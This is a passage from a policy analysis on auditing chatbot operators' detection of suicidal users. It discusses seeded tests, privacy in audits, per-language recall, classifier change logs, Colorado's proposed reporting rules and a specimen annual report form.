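An auditor can also test a system without reading real users' conversations. In a *seeded test*, the auditor opens ordinary accounts and sends messages written to be cases the system should detect. A language model can play the user, as in the VERA-MH test. With 138 seeded cases, the auditor could measure recall on those messages to within five percentage points, and could repeat the test after every update.

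The result applies only to the messages in the test. Test writers are unlikely to invent a private code of symbols and colors like the one an Ash user made up. Seeded cases also cannot be used to estimate precision in real traffic, because precision depends on the base rate and on what harmless users write. An operator may also easily recognize a test when a new account opens with a suicidal message.

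Some published tests have also become too easy. Stamatis and colleagues ran two of them on Ash and several general-purpose models, and nearly every model handled almost every prompt safely. The researchers sent the prompts straight to the models, without the classifiers, banners and instructions that a finished app may add. A regulator should run seeded tests through the app itself, because that is what people use.

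These tests are better at showing that a system fails than at showing that it works. If a chatbot ignores plain statements of suicidal intent from test accounts, a regulator can tell that something is wrong without reading 92,000 user-weeks of conversations.

### Access to private conversations

The audit of Operator C would require strangers to read 35,000 user-weeks of private conversation, more than 99% of them from people who were not at risk. An operator can limit the intrusion by removing names and contact details, keeping the text on its own secure system and letting the auditor take away only totals. These measures are imperfect because people also identify themselves through the stories they tell.

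Asking for consent, as the Ash study did, is more respectful but may bias the result. People who fear being reported are probably the least likely to agree, and they may also be the ones who hide their suicidal thoughts in indirect language.

Alternatively, the operator's staff could label the whole sample and an outside auditor could relabel a random tenth of it. Far fewer outsiders would then read private messages, and the operator would have to label honestly because it wouldn't know which tenth the auditor would check. The auditor would still have to draw the original sample.

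Operators that can be sued for failing to detect harm have a reason not to look for cases they missed, so few are likely to volunteer for an audit.

### Languages, groups and threshold changes

A system with 90% recall overall could have 93% recall in English and 60% in Vietnamese. Measuring recall to within five points in each of ten languages would take about 1,380 cases, ten times as many as measuring overall recall alone. For less common languages, an auditor may have to rely on seeded tests by native speakers.

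False alarms are much easier to compare. If reviewers read about 400 flagged user-weeks in each language, the auditor can estimate how many of that language's flags are wrong and divide by the number of harmless users who speak it. The same method works for age groups if the operator knows or estimates ages, but it rarely works for race or disability, which operators usually don't know.

An auditor also needs a log of every change to the classifier or its threshold. Each entry should give the date, the old and new settings, the reason, who approved the change, and the share of users flagged before and after. In the Ash study, the judge flagged 576 conversations in September and 224 in December, but most of that fall came from a change of rule. Under the December rule, the September figure would have been 258. If the team had not disclosed the change, readers could have mistaken its effect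 for a steep fall in suicidal users.

### Colorado's proposed rules

Colorado may soon require much more than California does. Colorado's chatbot act lets the attorney general add any metrics "necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability" of an operator's safeguards, according to the attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. On August 11, 2026, the attorney general's department proposed rules that would use this power.

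The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require an operator to report its number of crisis referrals and the total number of conversations in the same period. The operator would also report "referral accuracy", which is the same as precision: the share of referrals that went to users who had actually shown suicidal ideation or a risk of self-harm. It would have to explain how it finds and measures its failures, including missed cases, and list the metrics it uses with their values over time. If the department asked for records or a demonstration to verify any of this, the operator would have 30 days to comply.

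The draft also suggests describing the criteria for human review, when the operator contacts the police, and how it tells genuine risk from figurative language.

The most serious gap is that the August draft does not require operators to publish recall. An operator that must publish precision but not recall can improve the published number by raising its threshold and missing more people. The attorney general could close this gap without new legislation, since the act already allows additional metrics.

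The draft's definition of an "evidence-based method" is also awkward. Researchers must have tested the method's sensitivity and specificity, but the draft sets no minimum for either. Its examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the ninth question of the PHQ-9, which are questions for a person to answer. A reviewer with a transcript can't ask them, and a questionnaire's accuracy is poor evidence of how well a reviewer can guess the answers. (The definition refers to a section of Colorado's act, so Colorado, like California and Hawaii, evidently requires such methods for measuring suicidal ideation.)

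The August draft also makes the first report, "covering calendar year 2027", due on July 1, 2027, halfway through that year, which is presumably a mistake.

The department issued a revised draft of the rules on October 6, keeping the effective date of January 1, 2027. The rules were still not final when it held a public hearing on October 26. On behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and for a published estimate of the costs. The department had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also objected to the timetable. The privacy group EPIC and two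 other organizations asked for stronger rules.

Tobey and colleagues suggest that regulators and courts outside Colorado could look to the final rules, because no other state with such a law has comparable guidance.

### A specimen annual report

European companies that scan for child abuse material each calculated their error rates differently, so the results could hardly be compared. A standard form could prevent the same problem with chatbots. The table shows what Operator C might report, with invented entries where the earlier example does not supply them. The last column shows whether California's act or Colorado's August draft already calls for each item.

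| Item | Specimen entry | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a case | User expresses suicidal thoughts of their own, active or passive | Suggested in Colorado |
| Amount of use | 10,000,000 user-weeks | Colorado, in conversations |
| Crisis referrals | 140,000, in 113,350 user-weeks | Both |
| Estimated base rate | 0.15% | Neither |
| Precision | 12% (range 10–14%) | Colorado |
| Recall | 90% (range 82–94%) | Colorado, only if the operator already uses it |
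| Harmless users flagged | 1.0% in an average week, 15% at least once in the year | Neither |
| Cases that received no crisis resources from any part of the system | 4% (range 1–11%) | Neither |
| Audit sample | 1,000 flagged and 34,000 unflagged user-weeks, drawn by an outside auditor | Neither |
| Agreement between blinded reviewers | Kappa of 0.70 | Neither |
| Recall by language | English 92%, Spanish 81% | Neither |
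| Harmless users flagged weekly, by language | English 0.9%, Spanish 1.6% | Neither |
| Changes to model or threshold | Two, with the share of users flagged before and after each | Partly, in Colorado |
| Stronger responses | 9,000 human reviews, 40 calls to a trusted contact, 3 police referrals, with known outcomes | Colorado suggests the criteria, not the numbers |

A regulator comparing two operators should look first at recall and at the share of harmless users flagged. Precision is less suitable because it also depends on the base rate. These comparisons require both operators to use the same definition of a case, which the regulator would have to write.

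Small operators could not fill in the whole form. A company with 1,000 weekly users and a base rate of 0.15% would have about 78 cases a year. Even if reviewers read every conversation, they could estimate the classifier's recall only to within about seven percentage points. Colorado's August draft sorts operators into five sizes but requires the same content from all. Small companies that buy the same classifier could pay for one audit together if their users are similar enough for the result to apply to each company.
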